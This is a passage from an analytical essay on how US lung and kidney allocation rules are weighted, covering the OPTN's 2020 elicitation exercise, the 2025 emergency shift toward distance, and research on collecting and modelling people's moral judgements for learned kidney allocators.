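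If the participant had instead rated efficiency 5 against urgency, the three answers would be circular and the ratio would be about 1.6. The arithmetic would still produce weights (28, 33 and 39 percent), so whoever runs the exercise has to check the ratio before using them. A good ratio also doesn't show that the priorities are good, since someone who thought distance nine times as important as urgency could get one by answering every other question to match.

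Another problem with asking which consideration is more important is that the answer should depend on the amounts involved. A day of expected survival may matter less than 1,000 miles of travel but more than one mile. The lung exercise did not give amounts. According to OPTN (2020), one committee member found it unsettling to see what the answers implied about distance, and would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. UNOS staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between detailed scenarios, but believed it would work less well with patients.

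### The 2020 lung exercise

The OPTN opened the exercise to the public from August 4 to October 1, 2020, and nearly 200 people took part. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44 percent of participants, patients 31 percent, procurement organisation staff 9 percent, other medical and research professionals 7 percent, members of the general public or others 5 percent, and laboratory staff 4 percent.

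The 57 "patients" included relatives and donors. Of them, 67 percent were transplant recipients or their families, and only 17 percent, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or had a family member who was. Many lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. UNOS staff argued that informed participation mattered more than a large sample. That is fair if the aim is to collect reasons, but the average weights from such a sample are hard to treat as the view of any larger group.

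The groups' disagreements partly reflected their work. Procurement staff gave more weight to placement efficiency than others did. They also ranked past living donors highest, which UNOS staff suggested might reflect procurement staff's experience with kidneys, where past donors already had priority. Most other groups put children and post-transplant survival near the top and urgency in the middle. When UNOS staff compared urgency and post-transplant survival alone, they found that every group gave survival at least 44 percent of the weight. The Lung Allocation Score gave it 33 percent, and the committee's own answers gave it about 25 percent.

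The committee and the other participants may have differed partly because they read the question differently. The exercise defined post-transplant survival as survival for one year, which nearly all lung recipients achieve, so committee members saw little reason to rank people by it. The comments suggest that many other participants were thinking of longer survival. Two people with the same values could therefore give opposite answers, and no consistency ratio would reveal the misunderstanding.

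UNOS staff converted the weights into exchange rates to see what the answers meant in practice. An exchange rate is how much one consideration must change to add as many points to the score as a given change in another.

| What is traded | Old rule | Committee's answers | Public exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less expected survival on the waiting list, in extra days of survival after transplant | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
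| One day less expected survival on the waiting list, in nautical miles closer to the donor | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day more expected survival after transplant, in nautical miles closer to the donor | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

The figures for distance apply only to longer trips, where teams fly, because the distance scales were not linear. The committee and the public gave distance almost the same weight, 9 and 10 percent, but by the public's answers an extra day of life after a transplant was worth nearly 30 nautical miles, compared with only 17 by the committee's. Under both sets of answers, a child anywhere in the country ranked ahead of an otherwise identical adult at the donor's own hospital.

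The committee then took an informal poll on each pair. Members preferred children to urgent patients by 13 to 1 and urgency to placement efficiency by 14 to 1, with one member in each poll calling the two equal. Some argued that a 50-year-old has already had chances that a child has not. Others pointed out that only about half of recipients under 18 live for five years after a lung transplant. On efficiency, one member described a plane crash that killed a transplant team from their hospital, a risk of long-distance travel that survival forecasts do not include.

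UNOS staff also gave members an interactive tool that let them change the weights and see how candidates moved up or down in three sample match runs. Members were to repeat the exercise themselves and agree on a set of scenarios for the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) to simulate.

The final weights only partly followed the survey. Placement efficiency got 10 points, which matches the public result, and children got 20, a little less than either set of answers implied. Past living donors kept 5 points, although 10 of the 15 members polled had wanted to remove that priority. In another poll, 18 of 19 members had ranked biological disadvantage above post-transplant survival, yet survival got 25 points and biological disadvantage got 15. The switch from one-year to five-year survival probably explains much of that reversal, since the vice chair had said that a longer horizon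 would change her answer. Because of that switch, nobody who took part in 2020 was directly asked about five-year survival, which now carries a quarter of the weight.

### Early results

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths under the new score, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. Access seems to have improved for women, short candidates and some people whose antibodies rule out many donors. It remained worse for candidates with blood type O, those with the most antibodies and patients at hospitals that accept fewer organs.

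The OPTN had already corrected the blood type points in September 2023, about six months after the score took effect. Type O candidates face the most competition because they can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can go to candidates of any blood type. They now get the full points for blood type.

Lungs also travelled further. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, in a comment to the OPTN (ISHLT, 2024), credited the score with reducing deaths on the waiting list but noted that procurement organisations were dealing with more hospitals and making more offers to place each pair of lungs. Most of this evidence compares results before and after the change. At a meeting in November 2025, a HRSA representative objected that nobody could attribute the improvements to the score alone. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the rise in out-of-sequence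 allocation that HRSA was then blaming on the score.

### The move to 15 percent

HRSA reported in October 2025 that procurement organisations had skipped lung candidates more often since the score took effect, and it suspected that match runs had become too complicated. The median number of different hospitals among the first 25 candidates had risen from roughly 8 to 15, according to OPTN (2025), and an organisation with that many hospitals to call might offer the lungs to one that usually accepts. On October 16 the OPTN's board told the lung committee to consider giving nearby hospitals more points.

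The committee doubted this explanation because most skipping of lung candidates happened near the top of the list, before an organisation would have had to contact many hospitals. A HRSA representative suggested that skipping might be a learned behaviour, which changing the weights would not necessarily stop. Time limits also slow the process regardless of distance. The first response can take an hour and each later one 30 minutes, so one member calculated that reaching the 20th candidate could take at least 11 hours. Committee members preferred to let organisations make offers in batches, to act against the few organisations responsible for most of the skipping, and to finish introducing efficiency measures that the board had already approved.

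Early simulations gave distance more weight but kept the existing distance scale. They predicted shorter trips, but probably more deaths on the waiting list and worse access for type O candidates. The committee opposed any change expected to raise deaths. The board still asked for a proposal by November 20 (OPTN, 2025). Three days before that deadline, the committee reviewed three options, each with a new scale for turning distance into points.

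| Option | Change to the distance scale | Weight on placement efficiency | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls to half of the points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | Deaths on the list roughly stable |
| 2 | Falls to a quarter of the points over the same range | 15% | Slight rise in deaths, within the margin of error; smallest loss for children |
| 3 | As option 2, with full points for the first 100 nautical miles | 10% | Deaths begin to trend upward |

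All three options shortened the median trip by about 100 nautical miles. Options 1 and 2 cut the median number of hospitals among the first 25 candidates from 16 to 14, and option 3 cut it to 15. Short candidates, who already get fewer transplants and are mostly women, stood to lose slightly under all three.

All 12 members who voted chose to leave the score unchanged while they monitored the trend, according to OPTN (2025). The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose option 2 and three abstained.

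The board adopted option 2 by 30 votes to 2 on November 20, 2025, using an emergency procedure that allows public comment to come after a change. OPTN's summary of the meeting acknowledges that skipping of lung candidates had fallen close to its level before 2023, and that the short deadline had limited the modelling. In October, a HRSA representative had said the agency would not tell the committee which policy to make, but a later summary from OPTN (2026) describes the change as a response to a HRSA directive.

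HRSA had a serious argument that the committee's priorities were not fully in force anyway, because the published weights don't determine who gets an organ when organisations skip people on the list. The simulations assumed that everyone would follow the list, but organisations placed about 15 percent of lungs out of sequence in 2024. HRSA also argued that a points score exists partly so that the OPTN can adjust it when problems appear, and that delay exposed the network to lawsuits.

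But this argument supports enforcing the list more clearly than it supports changing the order. The evidence that distance caused the skipping was weak, skipping was already falling, and the expected gain was two fewer hospitals to call. The predicted harm was also small and uncertain, so the claim that the change will cause many deaths goes beyond the evidence too. Treating the matter as an emergency looks hardest to defend, especially since the new weights took effect only on May 7, 2026, more than five months after the vote, which left time for the usual comment period beforehand.

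Comments ran from May 20 to July 3, 2026, according to the OPTN. ISHLT (2026) strongly opposed the change and asked the board to reverse it, or at least to take no further step without better evidence. It argued that skipping had also risen for livers and kidneys after those organs began travelling further, although neither used a composite score. It also said the OPTN had not completed modelling that the lung committee requested. The lung programme at Penn Transplant Institute took the same position in a comment on the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The Lung Transplant Foundation also opposed the change and ran a campaign to gather more than 500 public comments.

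The emergency weights expire 12 months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them. The agenda OPTN (2026) published for the board's meeting on August 20, 2026, contained no item on the lung score.

### What five points can do

The board took the five extra points for distance from the other factors by multiplying each of their weights by 85/90. Distance now counts for more relative to every other factor, but the ratios among the others are unchanged, so urgency still trades off against post-transplant survival at the old rate.

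Suppose lung candidate A has 40 points from everything except placement and 2 points for placement, while candidate B, who is closer to the donor, has 36 and 5. A leads by 42 to 41. Under the new weights, the first figures shrink by 85/90 and the placement points grow by half:

A: (40 × 85/90) + (2 × 1.5) = 37.8 + 3 = 40.8

B: (36 × 85/90) + (5 × 1.5) = 34 + 7.5 = 41.5

B now gets the first offer, although neither patient's health has changed.

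This calculation holds the rating scales fixed, but the real change also replaced the two old distance scales with a single steeper one. To apply the published formulas, suppose that A is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor and B is 100, and that A still has 40 points from everything else and B still has 36.

| | A (1,000 nautical miles) | B (100 nautical miles) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights, old distance scales | 47.2 | 44.8 | A by 2.3 |
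| New weights, old distance scales | 48.5 | 47.3 | A by 1.3 |
| New weights, new distance scale | 41.5 | 47.2 | B by 5.7 |

The new weights alone would have left A ahead, so the new scale decides the outcome in this case. The advantage of being 100 rather than 1,000 nautical miles away rose more than fivefold, from about 1.7 points to 9.45, while the weight on distance rose by only half. That advantage used to equal about four months of expected survival after transplant and now equals two years. It is also now twice the entire allowance for blood type O.

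The headline figures of 10 and 15 percent barely show this. Changing a rating scale can matter more than changing a weight, so a committee asked to approve new weights should ask for exchange rates under the complete formula, as the lung committee did in 2020.

Detecting the effect on patients will be harder. The OPTN plans monthly figures on deaths, transplants and skipping, broken down by blood type, height, age and other traits. An SRTR representative warned the committee that deaths on the lung list are so uncommon that a real increase could go unnoticed for some time, and that patients who wait longer may survive to transplant but arrive much sicker. Skipping had also fallen before the new weights took effect, so a low rate afterwards would not show that they worked. As of June 2026, HRSA was still developing a public dashboard that would show skipping for each organ separately, according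 to OPTN (2026).

### Would cruder weights do just as well?

A result in psychology suggests that people may worry too much about exact weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared expert judgement with simple weighted sums. In one data set, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of only 0.19 with later faculty ratings. An equally weighted sum of the students' test scores, grades and the quality of their previous college had a correlation of 0.48. Weights fitted statistically to one group of students and then tested on another gave 0.38, because they partly reflected chance patterns in the first group. Dawes concluded that choosing the right considerations and knowing whether each should raise or lower the score matter more than weighting them precisely.

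A prediction model behind an allocation rule, such as a survival forecast, may be nearly as accurate with rough weights as with the best possible ones. Follow-up data can show how much accuracy the rough weights lose, but such data cannot test weights that express values.

Dawes did discuss one choice in which the weights expressed values. Police in Denver wanted a more effective bullet, and community groups objected. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, likely injury and danger to bystanders, then weighted the three equally. The combined scores identified a bullet with more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the one in use. Equal weights could settle the dispute because the new bullet was better on the disputed points, so almost any weights would have favoured it over the old one. When two patients need the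 same lung, one rarely ranks higher on every disputed criterion, so the decision can depend on the weights chosen.

Different weights produce similar rankings when the considerations tend to rise together, as grades and test scores do. Suppose two ratings have the same spread, and one score weights them equally while another gives the first rating three times the weight of the second. If the ratings correlate at 0.5, the two scores correlate at 0.96, so the choice of weights hardly matters. The correlation between the scores falls to 0.89 if the ratings are uncorrelated, 0.76 if they correlate at −0.5, and 0.55 if they correlate at −0.8.

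Urgency and expected survival after a transplant often conflict. The lung formulas use several of the same measurements for both, including whether a patient needs help breathing, and a patient in worse condition tends to gain points for urgency and lose them for expected survival. Dawes's result is least likely to hold for these patients. A committee can check how far it holds by re-ranking the patients in past match runs under several sets of weights that its members would defend, then counting how often a different patient comes first.

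## Collecting judgements for a system to learn from

The OPTN's lung committee collected people's judgements and then set the weights itself. A learned allocator would take its priorities directly from such judgements, so mistakes in collecting them can pass into its ranking. Researchers collect these judgements through elicitation, which means asking people structured questions to infer what they value.

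### The surgeon at 3 a.m.

The strongest case for learning from judgements starts with how badly people can judge under pressure. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a kidney surgeon woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would get a dead donor's kidney. He was still groggy, had only a few minutes to decide and no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. A hospital ethics committee has more time, but its members seldom read everything and may defer to a few colleagues.

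A match run now makes most such choices in the United States, so a surgeon would face one mainly where the rules leave the choice to a transplant centre, as they do for some livers in Britain. But people who write rules or answer surveys can also be ignorant or biased, so the argument applies to them too.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that nearly everyone thinks ignorance, confusion, strong emotion and bias make moral judgements worse, since people criticise their opponents for these faults. Correcting for them therefore holds people to their own standards. As a precedent, they cite Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who argued that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it and would reject it if they knew more. Similarly, a model might predict what the surgeon would decide if he were rested, informed and impartial.

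They reject two simpler ways to build such a model. Programming in moral principles means choosing between rival theories and then saying what happens when principles conflict. Letting a system find its own patterns in people's descriptions of moral problems avoids that choice, but it takes a great deal of data and gives no reasons that a patient could recognise. In their hybrid method, people supply the considerations and machine learning works out how those people combine them:

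1. Ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney.
2. Edit the answers by merging duplicates, clarifying vague ones and adding features that ethicists have proposed.
3. Show the list to new respondents and sort it into relevant, irrelevant and disputed features.
4. Construct pairs of patients in which relevant features conflict, and ask who should get the kidney, with a coin flip as a third option.
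5. Train a model to predict each person's choices from part of the answers, and test it on the rest.
6. Correct the predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias.

The moral argument depends on the sixth step, which is also the least developed. Researchers would look for ignorance by giving respondents different amounts of information and seeing whether their choices changed. They would look for confusion by comparing pairs that differ in three, six or nine features, since a feature that matters only when nine are shown may be a sign of overload. They would look for bias by checking whether Black and white patients who are otherwise alike have the same chance of a kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tried all of this, and they concede that confusion can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to context. For example, someone who considers how many children a patient has,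 except when the patient has been convicted of child abuse, is responding reasonably to context.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the model to advise the surgeon rather than replace him. It would learn from his own choices in hundreds of cases, and if it disagreed with him at 3 a.m., he would have a reason to stop and think or to call someone. Some critics fear that doctors who rely on such a tool will lose the ability to judge for themselves, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think that danger is overblown.

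Their argument supports this modest use well, but it gives less support to a system that ranks everyone on a national list, because removing a surgeon's errors does not remove his disagreements with other people. If he believes on reflection that parents should come first, the model will apply that view without his errors, and a childless patient will still have grounds to object.

### Whose judgements

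Lay people and doctors differ on which ways of allocating scarce treatment are fair. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* reports a Swiss survey of 1,267 people, who rated the fairness of nine ways to share 100 donated kidneys among 500 patients. Among lay people, 84 percent considered it fair to put the sickest first and 70 percent considered a waiting list fair. Persad and colleagues reject both principles. General practitioners were divided over waiting lists. They rated prognosis highest, with 80 percent calling it fair, though 75 percent also accepted putting the sickest first. When asked for the single fairest principle, lay people chose sickest first, while general practitioners chose a mixture of youth, prognosis and a lottery, which comes close to Persad and colleagues' proposal.

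Years of practice probably don't explain the gap, because medical students answered much like the general practitioners, while other health professionals answered more like lay people.

Sypek, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation*, found a similar split in Australia. They surveyed 1,082 members of the public and 206 professionals in kidney transplantation and organ donation. Respondents saw short lists drawn from 29 principles and picked the most and least important on each list. The researchers used these choices to score each principle from 0 for a group's lowest priority to 100 for its highest.

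| Principle | Public | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for those who have waited longest | 100 | 81 |
| Priority for patients who are hard to match | 95 | 82 |
| Priority for the sickest | 94 | 44 |
| Maximise quality of life | 93 | 85 |
| Maximise survival | 89 | 93 |
| Minimise waiting time across the list | 82 | 90 |
| Kidneys likely to last longest go to patients likely to live longest | 75 | 100 |

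The scores show the order of each group's priorities but not their strength, so a score of 44 does not mean that professionals think sickness hardly matters. The scores also don't measure how much of one principle people would give up for another, and a rule has to specify that trade-off.

Professionals know more facts than the public, and this may explain some of the disagreement between them. It is a reason to side with the professionals only where the disagreement is factual. The public gave a high score to maximising survival but a lower one to matching long-lasting kidneys with long-lived patients, although such matching is one way to maximise survival. Sypek and colleagues suggest that seeing the connection takes specialised knowledge. Professionals may have ranked sickness low for kidneys because they know that dialysis can keep people alive.

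If that is the whole explanation, the gap should close once the public learns these facts, as Marshall predicted for the death penalty. Researchers can test this by explaining the facts and asking again. Any remaining difference is about values, on which medical training gives no obvious authority. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) doubt, for example, that such training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

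Ethicists have a different kind of expertise, which lets them point out things respondents overlooked, such as the advantage that waiting lists give to people who register early. That is a good reason to show respondents the argument and see whether they change their minds, but a weak reason to replace their answers with the ethicist's, especially when ethicists disagree.

Patients know what waiting is like, yet general surveys include few of them. Only 48 of the Australians in the public sample were on dialysis or had a transplant. In *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, Tong, Jan and colleagues (2012) had six groups, totalling 37 people on dialysis or with a transplant, discuss and rank criteria. This gave the researchers reasons as well as rankings. Patients also have a personal interest in the outcome, since someone who has already waited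 six years gains from a rule that counts waiting time.

The public doesn't have a single view either. Sypek and colleagues found three clusters among their respondents. The largest, about 42 percent, mostly wanted to help the worst off. Roughly 29 percent put equal access first, and 30 percent favoured young people and longer survival. This last group was more likely than the others to be over 50, so its members weren't simply favouring themselves.

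The public supplies the organs and funds public hospitals, so it has a claim to be heard, but not every answer it gives is usable. In written comments, some of the Australians wanted to give people with tattoos lower priority or exclude them. In *Who decides who goes first?*, Battisti and Mannelli (2025) establish what would make criteria fair and legitimate before considering who should set them. Developers likewise need to separate the question of who supplies judgements for training from the question of who has authority to adopt the result. The two groups need not be the same, so an institution can take evidence from everyone and still refuse to rank patients by their tattoos.

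### Which considerations may count

Freedman and colleagues applied the early steps of the hybrid method to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They paid 100 online workers 85 cents each to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers then sorted the answers into categories and dropped those the UNOS system already used, such as medical compatibility.

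| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Life expectancy and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude to the operation and recovery | 6 | 0 |

These totals reflect which features came to mind, rather than votes on each one. Eighteen people said dependants should count, five said they should not, and the other 77 didn't mention them. Freedman and colleagues also used age as an example in the instructions, which probably raised its total. They accept that perhaps 30 people would have said yes if asked directly about criminal records.

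Asking people directly can give quite a different picture. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and raised features that the interviewees had not brought up themselves. Twelve of the 20 thought dependants relevant, most often because helping a parent also helps the children. Others thought that considering dependants was unfair to people without any. Respondents to a preliminary survey described by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg disagreed about features including dependants, mental health and criminal records. The vast majority ruled out race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance.

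Freedman and colleagues kept only the top three of their eight categories because support fell sharply after that, although all eight had more supporters than opponents. This cut-off excluded life expectancy after surgery, which eight people had supported and one had opposed, and which now carries nearly a quarter of the weight in the US lung score. The researchers then reduced the three remaining categories to age, drinking and a history of skin cancer for a survey in which 289 people compared pairs of patients.

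Survey answers about age may reflect views about life expectancy. Some people want age to count because the young have had fewer years, and others because the young have more years left. Eight of the interviewees used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. Suppose a fit 70-year-old would gain 15 years from a kidney and an ill 40-year-old would gain 10. People who care about years gained should choose the 70-year-old, and people who care about years already lived should choose the 40-year-old. If a survey shows only ages, both groups choose the 40-year-old, and a system trained on their answers will put the younger patient first whatever they meant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose varying life expectancy separately from age and health to find out which one people are responding to.

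A feature can still affect respondents' judgements after it is left out. Postcodes are related to race and wealth, so respondents who see a postcode may respond indirectly to both. Auditors need data on race to detect this, even though the model that ranks patients should not use those data.

A developer would do better to give respondents a full list of features, ask about each one directly and ask for a reason. The institution still has to decide which of the features respondents accept it may lawfully and decently use. For example, the law led the kidney committee to drop age matching, and eighty people naming age in a survey would not have changed that law.

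### Letting people decline to choose

Most of these surveys use pairwise comparisons. If respondents must pick patient A or patient B, a reluctant guess looks the same as a firm conviction. Suppose 40 out of 100 people prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 can't decide. If the undecided people pick at random, the survey will record about 60 votes for A and 40 for B. A system trained on the result can't distinguish this group from one in which 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B.

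This is why Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg let people flip a coin instead of choosing between patients. If someone flips when one patient would gain a year more than the other, but chooses when the difference is ten years, researchers learn which differences that person treats as significant.

People decline to choose between two patients for different reasons. A respondent may think that the patients have equally strong claims, may want more information, or may not want responsibility for the answer. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), a paper on representing people who will not choose, also draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, as with a great painter and a great composer.

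Asking again with one more expected year of life for patient A can separate some of these cases. Someone who thought the two patients exactly equal, and who values extra years, should now choose A. Someone who thinks the patients are on a par may still want a coin flip, as may someone who lacks information or doesn't want to decide. The simplest way to tell these last three apart is to ask for their reasons.

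Reluctance to make these judgements is common enough to plan for. Six of the 20 interviewees expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements, and some said that more information might change their answer. Many of the Australians who left comments for Sypek and colleagues felt poorly equipped to choose and wanted expert doctors to decide, and some spoke of "playing God". Doctors may be reluctant too. Keswani and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe kidney specialists who preferred to leave the social side of allocation to policy makers.

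The developer must also decide what the system should do when people are undecided. Both lay people and general practitioners in the Swiss survey rated lotteries very unfair, even though a lottery seems the natural answer. Someone who chooses to flip a coin in a survey may only mean that the question is too hard, and may expect a real institution to find out more before resorting to chance.

### Asking the same question again

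Most researchers ask each question once and treat the answer as the person's view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's answers stay the same by questioning them in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of kidney patients, including six pairs that were repeated in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. These are two of the repeated pairs from the second and larger of their two studies.

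| | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | Gains 20 years; 2 elderly dependants; 5 years waiting; could work 30 hours a week; normal weight | Gains 10 years; 1 elderly dependant; 5 years waiting; could work 20 hours a week; underweight |
| Patient B | Gains 5 years; no dependants; 3 years waiting; could work 40 hours a week; overweight | Gains 20 years; no dependants; 3 years waiting; could work 40 hours a week; obese |
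| Share of answers for A | 99% | 53% |
| Answers that went against the person's own usual choice | 1% | 14% |

Across the six repeated pairs in that study, people departed from their usual choice in 12 to 14 percent of answers to the controversial cases and 1 percent or less for the uncontroversial ones. The paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10 to 18 percent for controversial cases across both studies. Boerstler and colleagues' samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second after dropouts. Only five of those 52 answered every repeated pair consistently.

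A rate of 14 percent understates the problem for anyone who asks only once. If a person chooses A 86 percent of the time and each answer is independent, the chance that two answers differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24 percent. Still, people were much more consistent with themselves than with each other. The hard case split the group almost evenly, though most individuals usually repeated their own answer, so wavering does not explain the disagreement between people.

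The wavering seems to come mostly from close calls rather than carelessness. In the hard case, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. They also wavered more when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. In a close call, an error about the person's view matters least by that person's own standards, though it may still deprive a patient of the kidney.

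Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. With a simple linear method, models from different sessions of the same person agreed 83 percent of the time on average. Part of the disagreement arises because each session had only 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the session models still agreed only 89 percent of the time. Inconsistency in people's answers therefore accounts for about six of the 17 percentage points of disagreement.

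In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger study of what the changes mean, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The models fitted to a person's sessions also differed slightly more when the sessions were more days apart.

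Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Others kept using many features but changed how much each one counted. Models were less accurate for the second group. One kind of individually trained model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. This error rate also rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests.

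Keswani and colleagues set out several explanations for these patterns, which call for different responses from a developer.

| What may be happening | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| The person is tired or distracted and answers erratically | Ignore the changes, using training methods that tolerate errors |
| The person is tired and falls back on one or two features | Rely on answers given while the person considered everything |
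| The person is working out what matters and settling on it | Give later answers more weight |
| The person has not settled yet | Keep asking before training a final model |
| The person weighs each case afresh | Use current answers, and show the person where they conflict |

The second and third explanations can both lead a person to use fewer features in later sessions, but one is a reason to trust the earlier answers and the other to trust the later ones. Collecting more answers of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because the answers don't include the person's reasons. A developer who automatically favours the latest answers therefore assumes that people learn as they go, while one who averages all the answers assumes that the changes are noise.

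The study lasted only days, and its participants were lay people judging imaginary patients. Over several years, people might change their views much more, and for better reasons, such as a relative's illness or a new treatment.

### Asking people why

The 20 interviews give some of the reasons that surveys leave out. Keswani and colleagues asked each person to imagine being a community member on a hospital committee writing allocation rules, and then to talk through three pairs of patients.

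Half of the interviewees used a threshold or otherwise transformed the numbers they saw. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not whether there were one or two. One person faced a choice much like the hard case above, between a patient with a dependant who would gain 10 years and a patient with none who would gain 20. They chose the patient with a dependant, reasoning that ten years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child. A score based only on the difference between patients would treat 10 years against 20 the same as 2 years against 12, since both differences are 10 years. But the interviewee's reason doesn't apply to the second comparison, because a young child would not grow up in two years.

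Many people also took shortcuts. They ignored small differences, or went down their list of priorities until one clearly separated the patients. Someone who normally cared most about years gained would consider dependants only if the years were close. Others counted points for each patient. One gave patient A three points and patient B two, then added that some of the points mattered more. Most interviewees said assigning weights came close to how they thought, but they could not give exact numbers.

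People also gave different reasons for the same answer. Time on the waiting list meant urgency to some, years of suffering on dialysis to others, and a fair turn in the queue to others still. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they blamed the patient for the illness. These two groups will agree about most heavy drinkers but may disagree about someone who has been sober for ten years. If the survey includes no such patient, the system will have to rank one without direct evidence of how people would judge the case.

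Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds as they talked. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life. A survey would have recorded this as an inconsistency, but in the interview the person seemed to be discovering a reason to consider ability to work.

People in interviews may not know or admit what drives their judgements. Interviews are also expensive, and three comparisons per person are too few to train a system. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys. They also recommend citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group studies and debates an issue until it can agree on a policy.

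Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Some hoped it would be more impartial than people. Others worried about errors, bias against marginalised groups or a loss of empathy, and one feared that a machine would not set priorities the way they did. These views date from the first half of 2024 and come from people recruited online, who may be unusually comfortable with technology.

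One interviewee liked the idea of following a computer's answer and not having to "feel regret or guilt about it". That relief benefits the person deciding, but it conflicts with the 3 a.m. proposal, which depends on the surgeon treating a disagreement with the model as a reason to think harder.

### Signs of bad data

Heavy dropout is one warning sign a developer can look for before training a system. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 passed every attention check, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The people who stayed may be more patient or more interested in the subject than those who left. Comparing the two groups' first-session answers would show whether their priorities already differed.

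Answers can also depend on wording. The interviewers had told people that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, and four of the 20 then counted waiting time only once it reached that range. They might have used a different threshold if the briefing had given a different figure. Sypek and colleagues had a similar worry about their lifestyle principle, which they worded as equal access whatever a patient's past behaviour. It scored low with both groups, but they think a version giving priority to patients who had not contributed to their illness might have scored differently. Giving random halves of the sample different wordings would reveal such effects before they reach the model.

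Choices that contradict what people say should count are also a bad sign. For example, respondents may say that working hours should not count, yet favour patients who can work more. They may be using hours as a clue to health, or they may hold a preference they would disown. The developer should show them the pattern and ask which it is before a model learns from their choices.

Very high accuracy can be a warning sign too. If someone departs from their usual choice 14 percent of the time, no model can be expected to match more than 86 percent of their answers, even by always predicting the usual choice. A developer who reports 95 percent agreement on cases like these may have tested the model on answers from its training data. If the figure covers all cases, most of them may have been easy. The developer should report accuracy on the hard cases separately, next to the rate at which people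 agree with themselves.

The imaginary patients can also be unlike real ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the computer picked each feature at random and independently of the others, except in the repeated pairs and attention checks. This helps to separate the effects of different features, but real patients' features come in combinations, such as long waits with antibodies that make a match difficult. A system trained on random patients can therefore learn very little about the ones who compete for the same kidney. Pairs from past match runs, with identifying details removed, would show how well the collected judgements cover the choices the system will face.

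## Fitting a model and combining people who disagree

Pairwise comparisons show which of two patients people chose, but an allocation rule must also rank patients whom nobody compared. Researchers fit a statistical model to the comparisons to infer how people would rank these other patients, and then have to combine the views of people who disagree.

### From choices to scores

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each patient a score and assumes that the further apart two scores are, the more often people choose the patient with the higher one:

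probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being chosen. If 80 percent of people choose X over Y, they choose X four times as often as Y, so X's score is higher by ln 4, about 1.39. If 80 percent also choose Y over Z, X's score is 2.77 higher than Z's, and the model predicts that 94 percent would choose X over Z, even if no survey included that pair. If a survey did include it and only 85 percent chose X, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. The fitting procedure then finds the scores that make the actual answers most likely.

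A gap between scores measures how widely people agree, not how much they think is at stake. Suppose everyone would give a kidney to a patient who would gain ten years and a month rather than to one who would gain ten years. The model would then score the two patients very far apart, even though they differ by only a month. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, raise a similar objection. If 90 percent of people prefer a young patient to an old one, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

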